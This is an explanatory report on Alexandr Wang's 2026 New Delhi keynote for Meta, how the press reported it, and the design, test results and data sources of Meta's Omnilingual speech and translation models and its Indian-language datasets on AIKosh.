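# Meta's AI for India and the Global South: what Alexandr Wang presented in February 2026 and what followed

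## The New Delhi speech of February 2026 and its setting

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has its largest market in India. It builds AI features into its apps there, such as automatic translation of short videos, and releases some of its models for outside developers to download and adapt. On 19 February 2026 the company's Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, talked about both in a keynote at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He argued that Meta's AI was already useful across India, promised new models within months, and said he wanted AI to fit the needs of India and the wider Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific). By early evening Indian news sites were reporting that Meta would release models tailored to those needs, although Wang had not announced any.

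### Wang, Meta and the summit

Wang founded Scale AI in 2016, when he was a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Meta's biography of him, *Alexandr Wang*. Scale mainly labelled data. Its contractors around the world marked up the examples from which AI models learn, and its customers included Meta and OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, valuing it at about $29 billion, and hired Wang for a new "superintelligence" team (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, Associated Press). Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

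At the end of that month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, moved the company's AI businesses into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and appointed Wang Meta's first Chief AI Officer. In an internal memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do what it took for Meta to lead. Meta therefore hired Wang to compete at the frontier of model-building, but the summit he addressed eight months later had a different theme.

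The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 and was the fourth in a series of international AI meetings, after Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul and Paris. The first was a closed event about the risks of AI, while India's was open to 300,000 people, as Brookings noted. New Delhi was also the first host in the Global South, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a corresponding change of subject, from existential risk to questions such as how AI can "reach the last mile" and who controls the resources needed to develop it. In his address, published by PMIndia (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to be a means of inclusion, above all in the Global South. An Associated Press story in The Republic quoted his slogan for industry: "Design and develop in India. Deliver to the world."

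More than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration in the same spirit. Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant" to binding protection of rights. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) reports both facts and lists what Meta's rivals have pledged to India: $15 billion over five years from Google, $17.5 billion over four years from Microsoft, and $35 billion by 2030 from Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic opened Indian offices. Wang gave examples in his speech but announced no investment.

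### Weights, fine-tuning and what "open" means

Some of those examples depend on outsiders adapting Meta's models, which takes a little explaining.

An AI model is a very long calculation. It turns a sentence, a recording or a picture into numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers through many steps, and turns the result into text, sound or an outline on an image. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a program sets them automatically during training. The program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If L is the error, w a weight and η a small step size, each round replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w. The weights that result from many rounds determine what the model can do.

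Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from the weights of a trained model. For example, a developer can take a model that outlines everyday objects in photographs and train it on a much smaller set of medical scans, on which doctors have outlined tumours, until it can outline tumours too. This takes far less data and computing power because the model has already learned most of what it needs. But the developer needs access to the weights, or has to rely on a company that has them.

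An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and adapt, subject to its maker's licence. The weights of a closed model stay on the company's servers, and outsiders can only send it requests and receive answers. India has many languages, and a team there can fine-tune an open-weight model on one that its maker neglected. The team can also run the model in a hospital without sending patients' scans abroad, and keep its copy if the maker loses interest. Mark Surman of Mozilla said of open source at a summit event that "nobody can take it back from you", according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a report by OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology. OpenUK also warned that openness can be symbolic where computing is expensive.

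"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open-weight", because a developer who has only the weights can change a model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. In a paper on India's policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a dispute over models that companies market as open source while keeping data, code and methods closed. Meta has a stake in how people use the term. During the summit, Meta's *New Research Shows Open Source Is Accelerating India’s AI Market Growth* (2026) publicised a Linux Foundation study on how open technologies let Indian developers tailor tools to local languages, sectors and internet connections. OpenUK noted that Meta had commissioned the study, and objected to the study's association with contested "open source" claims about certain models.

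Meta had already been advising India to adapt existing models. At Davos in January 2026, Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said India's developers should build applications on existing models because foundation models cost too much to be a good use of Indian money (Storyboard18, 2026). Meta makes such models, so it has an obvious interest in that advice. But the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, recommended much the same to most countries and cited India's fine-tuned national models as a good example.

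### What Wang said

The speech ran to nearly 1,600 words and took under ten minutes. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Alexandr Wang* (2026) is a full machine-made transcript with some obvious errors, including a garbled sentence about brain tumours and leaves. The Singju Post's *Alexandr Wang’s Remarks @ AI Impact Summit (Transcript)* (2026) has that sentence intact and has fewer errors in names. Both transcripts have Wang referring to the Indian government's "AI Coach platform", which is evidently AIKosh, its platform for sharing AI datasets and models.

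He began with products, saying that creators across India use Meta's AI to translate Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, automatically into the viewer's language. He said small businesses talk to customers through WhatsApp business agents, AI programs that answer on the company's behalf, which owners "create in 10 minutes on their phones". They also use Meta's generative tools to make advertisements and reach customers "way more efficiently" than before, he said. He did not say how many creators, agents or languages were involved. The ten-minute figure is for setting up an agent and doesn't measure how well it answers.

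Wang then turned to work by Indian developers, including I-STEM, which has built a voice-first system that helps people with disabilities learn, look for careers and complete digital tasks. For instance, it converts textbooks into formats they can use. Wang said that more than 20 million Indians with disabilities lack access to education, jobs and digital services, but he did not say how many people use I-STEM or which Meta model it runs on.

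Researchers at Ashoka University used Meta's SAM 3 to make OncoSeg, which marks tumours and the organs that treatment might harm. SAM 3 is a segmentation model, meaning that it marks which pixels of an image belong to an object. Wang said OncoSeg "can help" radiologists and radiation oncology teams do in seconds what takes hours by hand, but he named no hospital that uses it. He also said AgriPoint had used the same technology to segment leaves so that farmers can judge the health of their crops.

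Wang said that Meta had "open-sourced" its Omnilingual models, which recognise speech in more than 1,600 languages and can adapt to a new one from a few audio samples. He predicted real-time voice-to-voice translation between all the world's spoken languages "in a few years", eventually in a pair of glasses. The Omnilingual models do only part of this, turning speech into text in the same language. Wang also said that Meta was providing datasets in 10 major Indian languages through AIKosh for others to build models with. India officially recognises 22 languages.

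He then told the audience they must be used to "grand but vague assertions" from big technology companies, and that Meta did not have to be vague. This is partly fair, since he had named organisations and tools that anyone can look up, but he gave no user counts or test results for any of his examples.

Wang turned to new models only after this. He said Meta would release them during 2026, the first "in the next couple of months", and integrate them deeply with its products. He said the first would be good and later ones would advance the state of the art. Meta began releasing them in April, under the name Muse Spark. Wang did not mention India or any language in this part of the speech. He also did not promise open weights, and Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

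That line comes from Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg's letter of 30 July 2025, which set out the idea that Wang now presented as the purpose of the new models. Wang defined personal superintelligence as AI that "knows you, your goals, your interests" and helps with whatever you are trying to do. He said it could help with a health plan covering diet, exercise and sleep, contact venues and arrange invitations for an event, and free up time for fishing, painting or travel. Zuckerberg had said that others in the industry wanted instead to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. By August 2026, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* was describing a personal agent that works around the clock for its user.

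A competent human assistant could do everything on Wang's list, so none of his examples requires "superintelligence". "Personal" means that the AI adapts to one individual. An AI that handled Tamil could do that very well for somebody in Chennai, even if nobody had designed it for India.

### The user figures

Wang said that three and a half billion people use at least one of Meta's apps every day, more than half a billion of them in India. A person who opens both WhatsApp and Instagram on the same day counts once. The figures cover everyone who uses the apps for any reason, so they do not measure how many people use Meta's AI. In the speech, however, the Indian figure comes immediately before the sentence "People are already using our AI to do amazing things", and a listener could easily mistake it for the number of AI users in India.

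Financial Express' *Meta makes AI personal, and India central* (2026) accurately reported that more than 500 million people in India use at least one Meta app daily. Business Today's *Meta's AI Chief Unveils Vision For Personal Superintelligence And India-Focused Innovation* (2026) omitted "daily" and wrote of over 500 million users across Meta's platforms. Storyboard18's January report on Kaplan gave a much higher figure for India, more than a billion monthly users across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The two figures can both be right, because more people open an app in a month than in a day, and a total across three apps may count the same person up to three times. Storyboard18 did not specify whether its total does.

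### From the speech to the headlines

Near the end of the keynote, Wang said that AI needs talent, energy, data and computing power, and that governments and industry should secure access to all four so that "you can build for your needs, not ours". This was the closest he came to contrasting India's priorities with Silicon Valley's, and he spoke of the audience rather than Meta doing the building. The quotation relies on Digital Watch's transcript, which is garbled shortly before it.

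A few sentences later he said he did not want "these amazing technologies to be one-size-fits-all". He wanted them to suit the challenges and opportunities of India, of societies across the Global South and of the rest of the world. He added that this would be possible only if the public and private sectors were on the same side. This was a conditional wish, and about 700 words, or some four minutes of speaking, separated it from his promise of new models.

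The organisers had scheduled Wang for 14:00 to 14:15, and by 15:30 ANI, one of India's large news agencies, had published a story that covered only existing tools. Lokmat Times' *Meta AI tools empower Indian creators, businesses* (2026) preserves its headline. A second agency, IANS, published a different version, timed at 17:20 in Lokmat Times' *New AI models tailored to address local needs in India, Global South* (2026). In its first sentence Wang announces new models, "adding that they will serve local needs in India and across Global South". The quotations further down, which The Morung Express' *New AI models tailored to address local needs in India, Global South* (2026) printed in full, do not show him saying this about the new models. One is about the models and another is about "these amazing technologies", and the reporter connected the two.

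Other outlets made the same link or strengthened it. People Matters wrote of a new generation of models "with a strong focus on serving local needs". The Mainstream's *Meta highlights India as key market to accelerate personal superintelligence vision* (2026) made the strongest claim, describing models "designed specifically for different markets". The link was wrong as a report of what Meta had announced, though it was not an absurd guess about the company's intentions, since a company that wants AI to suit every society presumably has its own models in mind.

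Many journalists reported the speech accurately. MediaNews4U's *New Meta AI models coming soon, India use-cases lead adoption* (2026) covered the new models and localised AI under separate headings. The Pioneer's *Meta's Wang bats for bold strategies to unlock AI's potential* tied the "one-size-fits-all" remark to cooperation between government and industry, as Wang had. Business Today (2026) led with personal superintelligence and did not report a model for India.

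Part of the explanation may be that the outlets worked from a written text. The Mainstream and MediaNews4U share small departures from the transcripts, such as "their Reels" and agents that businesses "created" in 10 minutes, which suggests that both used a prepared version of the speech or a sheet of extracts. The two passages could easily have been next to each other on a sheet of extracts. This is an inference from the wording, since no outlet described how it got its quotations.

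Wang had also appeared that week, on 18 February, in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, at an event called "Governing in the Age of AI". The fullest account is Business Today's *Enormous optimism in India vs anxiety in Western countries* (2026). Wang called 2026 "an inflexion point" and said that AI systems were contributing more and more to developing their successors. He also called India "a very positive case study" and said he had heard at a dinner the night before that it has more consumer AI startups than the United States. Asianet Newsable (2026) carried the same remarks. Neither account reports him promising a model for India.

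Some of this talk seems to have ended up in coverage of the keynote. The Mainstream quoted Wang stating the startup comparison as fact, without mentioning the dinner, and calling India "one of the most important countries for Meta, full stop". Neither statement is in the keynote transcript. The second may come from the Sunak conversation or another meeting that week. In the same quotation, Wang calls India one of the few countries where Meta "could scale personal superintelligence very fast". If he did say it, he was describing India as a place to spread a global product quickly, which is different from designing a product for India.

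## Open speech recognition for 1,600 languages, to November 2025

FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research group, released the Omnilingual ASR (automatic speech recognition) models on 10 November 2025, three months before Wang mentioned them in New Delhi. An accompanying paper explained how the models work, how well they did in tests and where the recordings came from. The models do cover more than 1,600 languages, as Wang said, but their accuracy varies enormously between languages. He also said that a language could be added from a few audio samples, but did not mention that each sample needs a written transcript.

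### Meta's earlier language models

The main obstacle to speech recognition in most languages is a shortage of transcripts. A speech recogniser normally learns from recordings with matching text, and hardly any such recordings exist for most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. In 2020 Meta's researchers published wav2vec 2.0, a method that learns most of what it needs from recordings without transcripts. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) credits it with drastically reducing the need for transcripts. But a model still needed some transcribed speech in a language before it could transcribe that language itself.

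No Language Left Behind (NLLB) translated text between 200 languages. According to *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), the paper on its successor, adding languages to a translation model usually makes it worse at the ones it already has, but NLLB showed that this was avoidable. NLLB still left out languages with little or no text. Models of this kind could also often interpret a small language without being able to write it reliably.

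Meta trained Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) with the wav2vec 2.0 method on about 500,000 hours of untranscribed speech in some 1,400 languages, then fine-tuned it on 45,000 hours of transcribed speech to recognise about 1,100 languages. Much of this language coverage came from religious recordings, which are clean and feature only a handful of speakers per language. Scripture read aloud also differs from the way people talk in a clinic or a market. MMS had a fixed list of languages, and adding to it took specialists and a lot of computing power.

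SeamlessM4T started from NLLB's decoder and added speech translation. It handled about 100 spoken languages, so it could not translate most of the languages that MMS could transcribe.

### Training on untranscribed speech

Omnilingual ASR has an encoder that turns sound into numbers and a decoder that turns those numbers into characters. The team first trained the encoder, which does most of the processing, using wav2vec 2.0 on a much larger scale.

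The method is a guessing game. The program cuts a recording into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 20 milliseconds, and converts each slice into a list of numbers. It hides some stretches of the sequence. For each hidden moment t, the encoder produces a description c<sub>t</sub> from the sound on either side. A separate component has meanwhile simplified the real slice to an entry q<sub>t</sub> in a limited catalogue of sounds. The encoder then has to pick out q<sub>t</sub> from a line-up that also contains 100 wrong entries, taken from other hidden moments in the same recording. The error that training tries to reduce is

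−log [ exp(sim(c<sub>t</sub>, q<sub>t</sub>)) / Σ exp(sim(c<sub>t</sub>, q)) ]

where sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are, and the sum runs over everything in the line-up. The error falls as the encoder's description becomes more like the true entry and less like the wrong ones. Filling gaps like this requires a grasp of which sounds tend to follow which, and at no point does anyone need to know what the speaker was saying.

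The team trained encoders of four sizes, from 300 million to 7 billion parameters (roughly, the model's weights). The largest previous speech models of this type had about 2 billion. The team used 4.3 million hours of recordings for training, nearly nine times as much as MMS used. About 3.84 million hours were in 1,239 identified languages, and the other 460,000 hours were in unidentified languages. The paper reports coverage of more than 1,600 languages in all.

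English and a few other languages would dominate training if each language were sampled in proportion to its hours of audio. The program therefore sampled each language in proportion to the square root of its share. If one language has 10,000 hours and another has 100, the first comes up ten times as often instead of a hundred times. The smaller language still comes up often enough to affect the model's weights.

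### Two decoders

The simpler decoder is a single layer on top of the encoder and uses a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At each time step, the decoder scores the 9,812 characters in the model's inventory, plus a blank. The program merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. With a hyphen for the blank, "k-oo-m-mm-t" becomes "kommt", and the blank between the two m's keeps them from merging. Many sequences collapse to the same word, and training adds up their probabilities, so nobody has to mark which instant of the recording belongs to which letter.

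The second decoder, which the team calls LLM-ASR, is designed like a large language model. It has 1.2 billion parameters and generates the transcript one character at a time, based on the audio and the text so far. It is more accurate than the CTC version but much slower. Users can also specify the language and script in advance, which helps with languages such as Urdu that are written in more than one script. CTC models often produce the wrong script for languages with little training data, which makes nearly every character wrong.

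### Adding a language from a few examples

The system's 1,600 languages still exclude thousands of others, so the team also trained a version of LLM-ASR to transcribe languages that were absent from its training. The paper calls this zero-shot recognition, which is slightly confusing because the model still needs examples of a language even though it needs no training on it.

In ordinary training, the model gets one recording and has to produce the transcript. For the zero-shot version, the team gave it several recordings in one language with their transcripts, then one more recording to transcribe. Training this way on many languages teaches the model to work out from the examples how a language's sounds correspond to its spelling. A speaker of a new language supplies a few recorded sentences with transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe. This involves no fine-tuning, so the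 model's weights don't change.

The paper and the company's announcement, Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), both specify paired audio and text. This matters a good deal for small languages, because somebody has to be able to write the language in a spelling that other speakers accept. The team included only languages with an established writing system. It found that one reference source lacked adequate information on the scripts of 2,586 languages, though some of those may well have a script that outsiders haven't documented.

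The zero-shot model also needs about 20 GiB of graphics memory and comes in only one size, 7.8 billion parameters, according to PyPI's *Omnilingual ASR Modeling Library*, the official download page. Meta's announcement said that a speaker could add a language without "access to high-end compute". This is a fair description of training, since adding a language this way requires none, but few villages or small language societies own a machine that can run the model, so most would have to rent one or find a partner.

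### Character error rate

The paper's main measure of accuracy is character error rate (CER). To calculate it, a program finds the smallest number of changes that would turn the model's transcript into the correct text. If S is the number of wrong characters, D the number missing, I the number added and N the length of the correct text, then

CER = (S + D + I) / N

The paper includes an example in German, which the team had left out of training. The correct text was "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"), which has 22 characters including spaces. The CTC model produced "vas comt als nekstes", with four wrong characters (v for w, c for k, e for ä, k for c) and two missing ones (an m and an h), for an error rate of 6/22, or about 27%. The zero-shot model, given a few German examples, produced "was komt als nächstes". It dropped one m, for an error rate of 1/22, or 4.5%.

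Both transcripts are understandable when read aloud, but CER counts departures from the standard spelling, and a model that wasn't trained on a language will spell words as they sound. The rate can exceed 100% because a model may add more characters than the correct text contains.

The paper often uses a CER of 10% as its threshold for acceptable quality, and calls this "very coarse". The threshold is also less strict than it may sound. If errors fell at random, a five-letter word would have a 59% chance (0.9<sup>5</sup>) of being fully correct, so about two words in five would contain a mistake. Real errors cluster, so fewer words are affected. Such a transcript may still be good enough for searching an archive but not for a medical record.

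### Results by amount of training data

In one of the paper's broad evaluations, the largest LLM-ASR model had an average CER of 7.1% and reached 10% or less in 1,237 of 1,570 languages, or just under 79%. Meta rounded this down to 78% in its announcement and applied it to all 1,600-plus languages.

Accuracy depended heavily on how much transcribed speech the team had for a language. The 249 languages with more than 50 hours had an average character error rate of 3.1%, and 236 of them were below 10%. Of the 881 languages with between 10 and 50 hours, 841 were below 10%. The 546 languages with less than 10 hours, about a third of those supported, averaged 18.0%, and only 195 of them (36%) were below 10%.

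The kind of recording matters too. For languages that reached the training data through new recordings of natural speech, the average error on such speech was 22.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model trained without those recordings. That still means more than a fifth of the characters were wrong, in languages that make up most of the 500 Meta advertised as new to speech recognition. On 13 languages that the model already knew from other sources, adding the new recordings cut the error from 39.5% to 11.5%. The earlier data for those languages consisted largely of clean recordings of people reading aloud, which evidently prepared the model poorly for natural speech.

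This is a reason to be wary of some of the best averages. The paper reports an average of 2.0% for 83 languages it groups under the Amazon basin. That is remarkable for languages with so little recorded speech, and is probably partly because the tests used clean readings by a few speakers. The 389 Atlantic-Congo languages, a family spoken across much of sub-Saharan Africa, averaged 9.3%, and 280 of them met the 10% mark. The Afro-Asiatic group, which includes Hausa and Amharic, was the only one of 14 groups to average above 10%, at 11.8%.

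To test the zero-shot model, the team kept 32 languages out of training. On these languages, the CTC model, with no examples, had a character error rate of 26.3%, and the ordinary LLM-ASR model had one of 31.0%. The zero-shot model's rate was 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten, the most the team tried.

That last figure is lower than the 18.0% for languages with under 10 hours of training data, but this does not mean that ten sentences work better than several hours of recordings. The two averages cover different languages and recordings, and half of the 32 languages were well-recorded ones, including German, that the team had removed for the test. Keren and colleagues write that zero-shot performance "cannot yet match that of fully trained systems".

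Another experiment, with a different set of 32 languages, shows that the model is far from making full use of its examples. Choosing five examples similar in meaning to the target cut the error from 17.9% to 15.9% on one set of recordings. The team then gave the model five copies of the recording it was about to transcribe, each with the correct text, and it still got 11.6% of the characters wrong. The Decoder reported Meta's estimate that the method could in theory reach more than 5,400 languages, but with results like these, the output would often be a rough draft for a speaker to correct.

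### Comparison with Whisper, USM and MMS

The paper compares Omnilingual ASR with three earlier systems: OpenAI's widely used Whisper, Google's Universal Speech Model (USM), and Meta's own MMS. Each comparison below gives the average character error rates of the 7-billion-parameter LLM-ASR model and one earlier system on the same test.

| Rival | Test recordings | Languages | Rival's CER | Omnilingual ASR's CER |
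|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS | 81 | 22.6% | 5.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Common Voice | 76 | 55.6% | 6.4% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Multilingual LibriSpeech | 8 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| USM (best version) | FLEURS | 102 | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| MMS | FLEURS | 102 | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| MMS | MMS-Lab | 1,143 | 2.1% | 1.9% |

The very large gap in average error between Omnilingual ASR and Whisper overstates the difference that most users would notice, because Whisper's average is dominated by a number of languages in which it fails badly. Whisper was slightly better on the eight languages of Multilingual LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings in widely spoken languages. Omnilingual ASR did better than Whisper in 65 of the 81 languages compared on FLEURS, including 24 of the 34 that are among the world's 50 most spoken.

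Omnilingual ASR also had an advantage in these tests because its training data included other recordings from FLEURS, Common Voice and Multilingual LibriSpeech, which are similar to the test recordings in style and sound quality. The team measured how much this matters by training smaller models with one collection left out. The error rose from 12.0% to 21.0% on FLEURS and from 19.6% to 33.5% on Common Voice. These are different models from the one in the table, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but they suggest that a developer with a new kind of audio, such as phone calls to a farm helpline, should expect worse results than the table shows.

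The margins against USM and MMS are small. Google has not released USM, so the team used Google's published figures. USM's encoder learned from 12 million hours of audio, almost three times as much as Omnilingual ASR's. The narrow win over MMS is perhaps more informative, because it shows that Meta's earlier model was already nearly as accurate on clean speech in the languages it covered. Omnilingual ASR added hundreds of languages and better handling of natural speech, where a larger model seems to have helped more than extra audio. On the new recordings of natural speech, an Omnilingual ASR encoder the size of MMS's got 24.1% of characters wrong, against 25.2% for MMS's own encoder with the same fine-tuning. Increasing the encoder from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters reduced the error rate to 20.8%.

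### The recordings and the people who made them

Because existing collections lacked so many languages, Meta commissioned its own. It planned to record ten native speakers for an hour each in 350 to 400 languages. By the time of the paper, the training portion of the resulting Omnilingual ASR Corpus held 3,350 hours in 348 languages, an average of just under ten hours per language. Some languages fell short because the contractors couldn't find ten speakers in time.

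Speakers talked without a script, which produced the spontaneous speech that scripture readings lack. They chose from more than 1,500 questions, such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and answered in their own language at a normal pace. They could wander off the subject, and one who began by imagining life as a bird ended up describing the nesting habits of the local species.

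Fieldworkers recorded speech in places including Liberia and Pakistan. Transcribing speech was often harder than recording it, because some fluent speakers weren't comfortable writing their language and some devices didn't support the script. In those cases, typists on site did the transcription, or people wrote by hand and someone else typed it up later. Meta had second contractors check samples from 206 languages, and they found mislabelled material in 20, which suggests how hard it is to identify the language of a recording.

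Meta also funded or supported collections run by others. African Next Voices, a consortium led by Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria in South Africa and Data Science Nigeria, contributed 7,200 hours in 13 languages. The Gates Foundation also supports the consortium. A fund run through Mozilla's Common Voice, where volunteers donate recordings, added 1,940 hours in 177 languages. A partnership between Lanfrica and NaijaVoices produced 110 hours in 11 African languages, including Igala, Urhobo and Serer. African Next Voices averages more than 50 times as many hours per language as that partnership because its languages are among the continent's most widely spoken. Outside Africa, Meta's partners included the Center for Language Engineering in Pakistan and groups working on Sorbian, Ladin, Ligurian and Faroese in Europe.

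Local organisations recruited the speakers for the commissioned recordings and paid them. Meta's announcement does not say how much.

### Taking language data from communities

Keren and colleagues acknowledge the objection that, in work like this, a wealthy outside institution may take recordings from a community, build something with them and return nothing of value. Who owns the recordings is important to people whose language is bound up with their identity, and who may have a history of outsiders taking things from them. They say that some researchers have avoided small languages altogether for fear of doing harm.

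The authors reply that leaving these languages without speech recognition also does harm. Oral archives remain impossible to search, and people go without dictation, subtitles and voice-based accessibility tools. Younger speakers may drift towards a dominant language that has these tools. They add that they worked with local partners, paid the speakers and released models that communities can adapt without asking Meta.

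The first argument is a good reason to build speech recognition for small languages, but it doesn't settle who should control the result. A community could want the technology and still object to a particular company holding the data. Payment only partly addresses this, because it goes to individuals, while a language belongs to everyone who speaks it. The paper acknowledges that some communities may prefer unpaid, voluntary participation and that others may feel financial pressure to take part, although it says the researchers did not see this happen. It also warns that the models could be used for surveillance or unwanted moderation.

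Open release gives communities something back, and Meta cannot later start charging for it. Mark Surman said at the New Delhi summit that nobody can take open source back from you. That also applies to the communities whose voices were recorded, who can't withdraw the recordings once they are published. Anyone may use them, including companies and governments that the speakers would never have agreed to help.

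### What Meta released

Meta put the models and code under the Apache 2.0 licence and the commissioned recordings under CC-BY. Both licences allow commercial use and adaptation, with conditions such as giving credit. Outsiders get the training recipes and some of the data as well as the weights, but they cannot rebuild the models from scratch because the rest of the data was not released. The commissioned corpus makes up about 3% of the paper's stated total of 120,710 hours of transcribed speech, although the parts it lists add up to more. Much of the rest comes from internal or licensed collections, and the untranscribed audio also included a large internal collection. Wang's word "open-sourced" therefore fits the code and weights better than the data.

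For a developer who wants one language to work well, fine-tuning is probably more useful than the zero-shot version. The team fine-tuned small CTC models on 11 languages, each with less than ten hours of transcribed speech. Fine-tuning the smallest, with about 300 million parameters, took an hour on 32 graphics processors, and it beat the general 7-billion-parameter LLM-ASR model on six of the 11 languages. In Nigerian Fulfulde, its character error rate was 16.4%, against 26.8% for the larger model. A model of that size needs about 2 GiB of memory to run.

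According to the paper, health workers in Nigeria already use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe Hausa in community clinics, with the aim of improving records and patient care. The paper does not report whether either has improved.

The first release accepted only recordings shorter than 40 seconds. In December 2025, according to PyPI, Meta added more accurate versions of both model types and a variant of LLM-ASR for recordings of any length. Developers could not yet fine-tune that variant with the supplied recipes.

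### Successors in 2026

Meta next introduced Omnilingual MT, a successor to NLLB that translates text, on 17 March 2026, according to Slator's *Meta Targets 1,600 Languages in AI Translation*. It can translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with results better than chance. That is a low bar, so Alastruey and colleagues also estimated quality on a five-point scale, where 2.5 means roughly that a translation conveys the core meaning of most sentences. When translating Bible passages into English, the main version passed 2.5 for 440 languages, compared with 221 for NLLB. Old and new models alike passed a stricter mark of 3.5 for about 130 languages, so the progress was in making poor translations passable.

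Human judges compared Omnilingual MT with the strongest rival in 57 language pairs. It scored higher in 44 of them, with an average of 3.38 against 2.67. Some of the largest gains were between French and Wolof, the most widely spoken language of Senegal. Both systems mostly got the lowest possible score when translating from Hausa into Central Kanuri in Arabic script. The paper's conclusion says that the evaluation data are public and encourages others to use its "recipes" for the models, but it does not promise to release the weights.

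The other successor handles speech. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that converts a sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that a sentence and its translation get nearly the same list. The model's speech version builds on Omnilingual ASR's encoder and covers 177 spoken languages. A decoder can turn the list into English text. On 101 languages, this scored 21.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation. The older SeamlessM4T scored 22.0, and a translation version of Omnilingual ASR scored 20.8. The new model came close to SeamlessM4T without any training on translated speech, which is impressive as research.

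A developer could also use Omnilingual ASR to transcribe speech and Omnilingual MT to translate the transcript, as Alastruey and colleagues suggest. Mistakes in the transcript would carry over into the translation, and the languages with the worst transcripts tend to have the worst translations too. The voice-to-voice translation that Wang predicted would also require speaking the result aloud, which none of the three Omnilingual systems does.

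## Indian languages: shared datasets and independent tests

In February 2026 Wang offered India two kinds of language resource, the Omnilingual speech models and a set of files on AIKosh. The files contain AI-generated text and no speech, and AIKosh's counters show few downloads. Outside researchers have tested the speech models on Indian phone calls. The larger model made nearly twice as many errors as an open model from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, although it did better on two languages not on India's official list.

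### Why Indian speech is hard to transcribe

India has 22 officially recognised languages, known as the scheduled languages, but people speak many more. Keren and colleagues note that VAANI, a recording project at the Indian Institute of Science, is collecting natural speech in over 100 languages of the subcontinent. Hindi and Marathi share a script, but Bengali, Tamil and Telugu each have their own, and Urdu uses Arabic letters. A speech recogniser must therefore produce the correct script as well as the correct words.

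Code-switching, or mixing two languages in one conversation or sentence, further complicates testing. For example, "mujhe appointment reschedule karna hai" ("I need to reschedule the appointment") is a Hindi sentence with two English words. A Hindi transcript would normally put those words in Hindi script, where English loanwords rarely have a standard spelling. Two careful typists may therefore spell them differently, and a test that accepts only one spelling counts the other as a mistake.

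Languages also vary from district to district, but most collections of recordings contain only the standard dialect, according to *RESPIN-S1.0*, which describes a large set of dialect recordings. Transcripts are scarce too. *IndicVoices* describes 7,348 hours of mostly spontaneous speech from 16,237 people in 22 languages. Its team had transcribed 1,639 of those hours, with a median of 73 per language.

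### What Meta put on AIKosh

AIKosh is part of the government's IndiaAI Mission, according to Odisha Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026). AIKosh's page on the donation, *Large-Scale Multilingual Training Datasets for Large Language Models*, credits Meta and Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds language and speech models. The page describes 14 datasets with 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu.

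All of this text is synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote it, so there were no speakers to record or pay. The datasets are for training chatbots and similar systems, and cover tasks such as reasoning, conversation, coding, translation and summarising. Some of the text is formal, some imitates the way people mix English with Hindi or Tamil ("Hinglish" and "Tanglish"), and some converts Indian languages between their own scripts and the Roman letters many people use when typing on a phone. The datasets are useful because little ready-made material of this kind exists for most of these languages. But a model trained on them may also pick up any unnatural phrasing or mistakes from the model that wrote them.

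The page links to ten datasets totalling about 8.6 gigabytes, and two collections of reasoning examples make up almost nine-tenths of that. One is called "Nemotron GPT oss Reasoning", after models by NVIDIA and OpenAI. Another shares its name with GSM8K, a well-known set of English school maths problems. The names suggest that at least part of the donation is existing English material translated or adapted for India, though this isn't stated on the page.

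The donation also includes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Scout that the partners fine-tuned on some of the data. The model has 109 billion parameters and uses 17 billion at a time. AIKosh reports "measurable improvements" in its handling of Indian languages but gives no scores, and there seem to be no independent tests. The included training scripts may be more useful than the model, a 162-gigabyte download, because developers can apply them to smaller models.

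The page doesn't list a licence, a release date, the number of sentences or the partner that generated the text. AIKosh showed the files as nine months old, which is consistent with a release around the time of the summit. Each of the ten linked datasets had between 3 and 17 downloads, 91 in all, and the Llama model had 23. These counts may understate the data's influence, because one capable laboratory could do more with it than many casual users, and any copies shared elsewhere wouldn't be counted. But the page lists nobody who has built anything with the data.

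### Large and small languages in Meta's results

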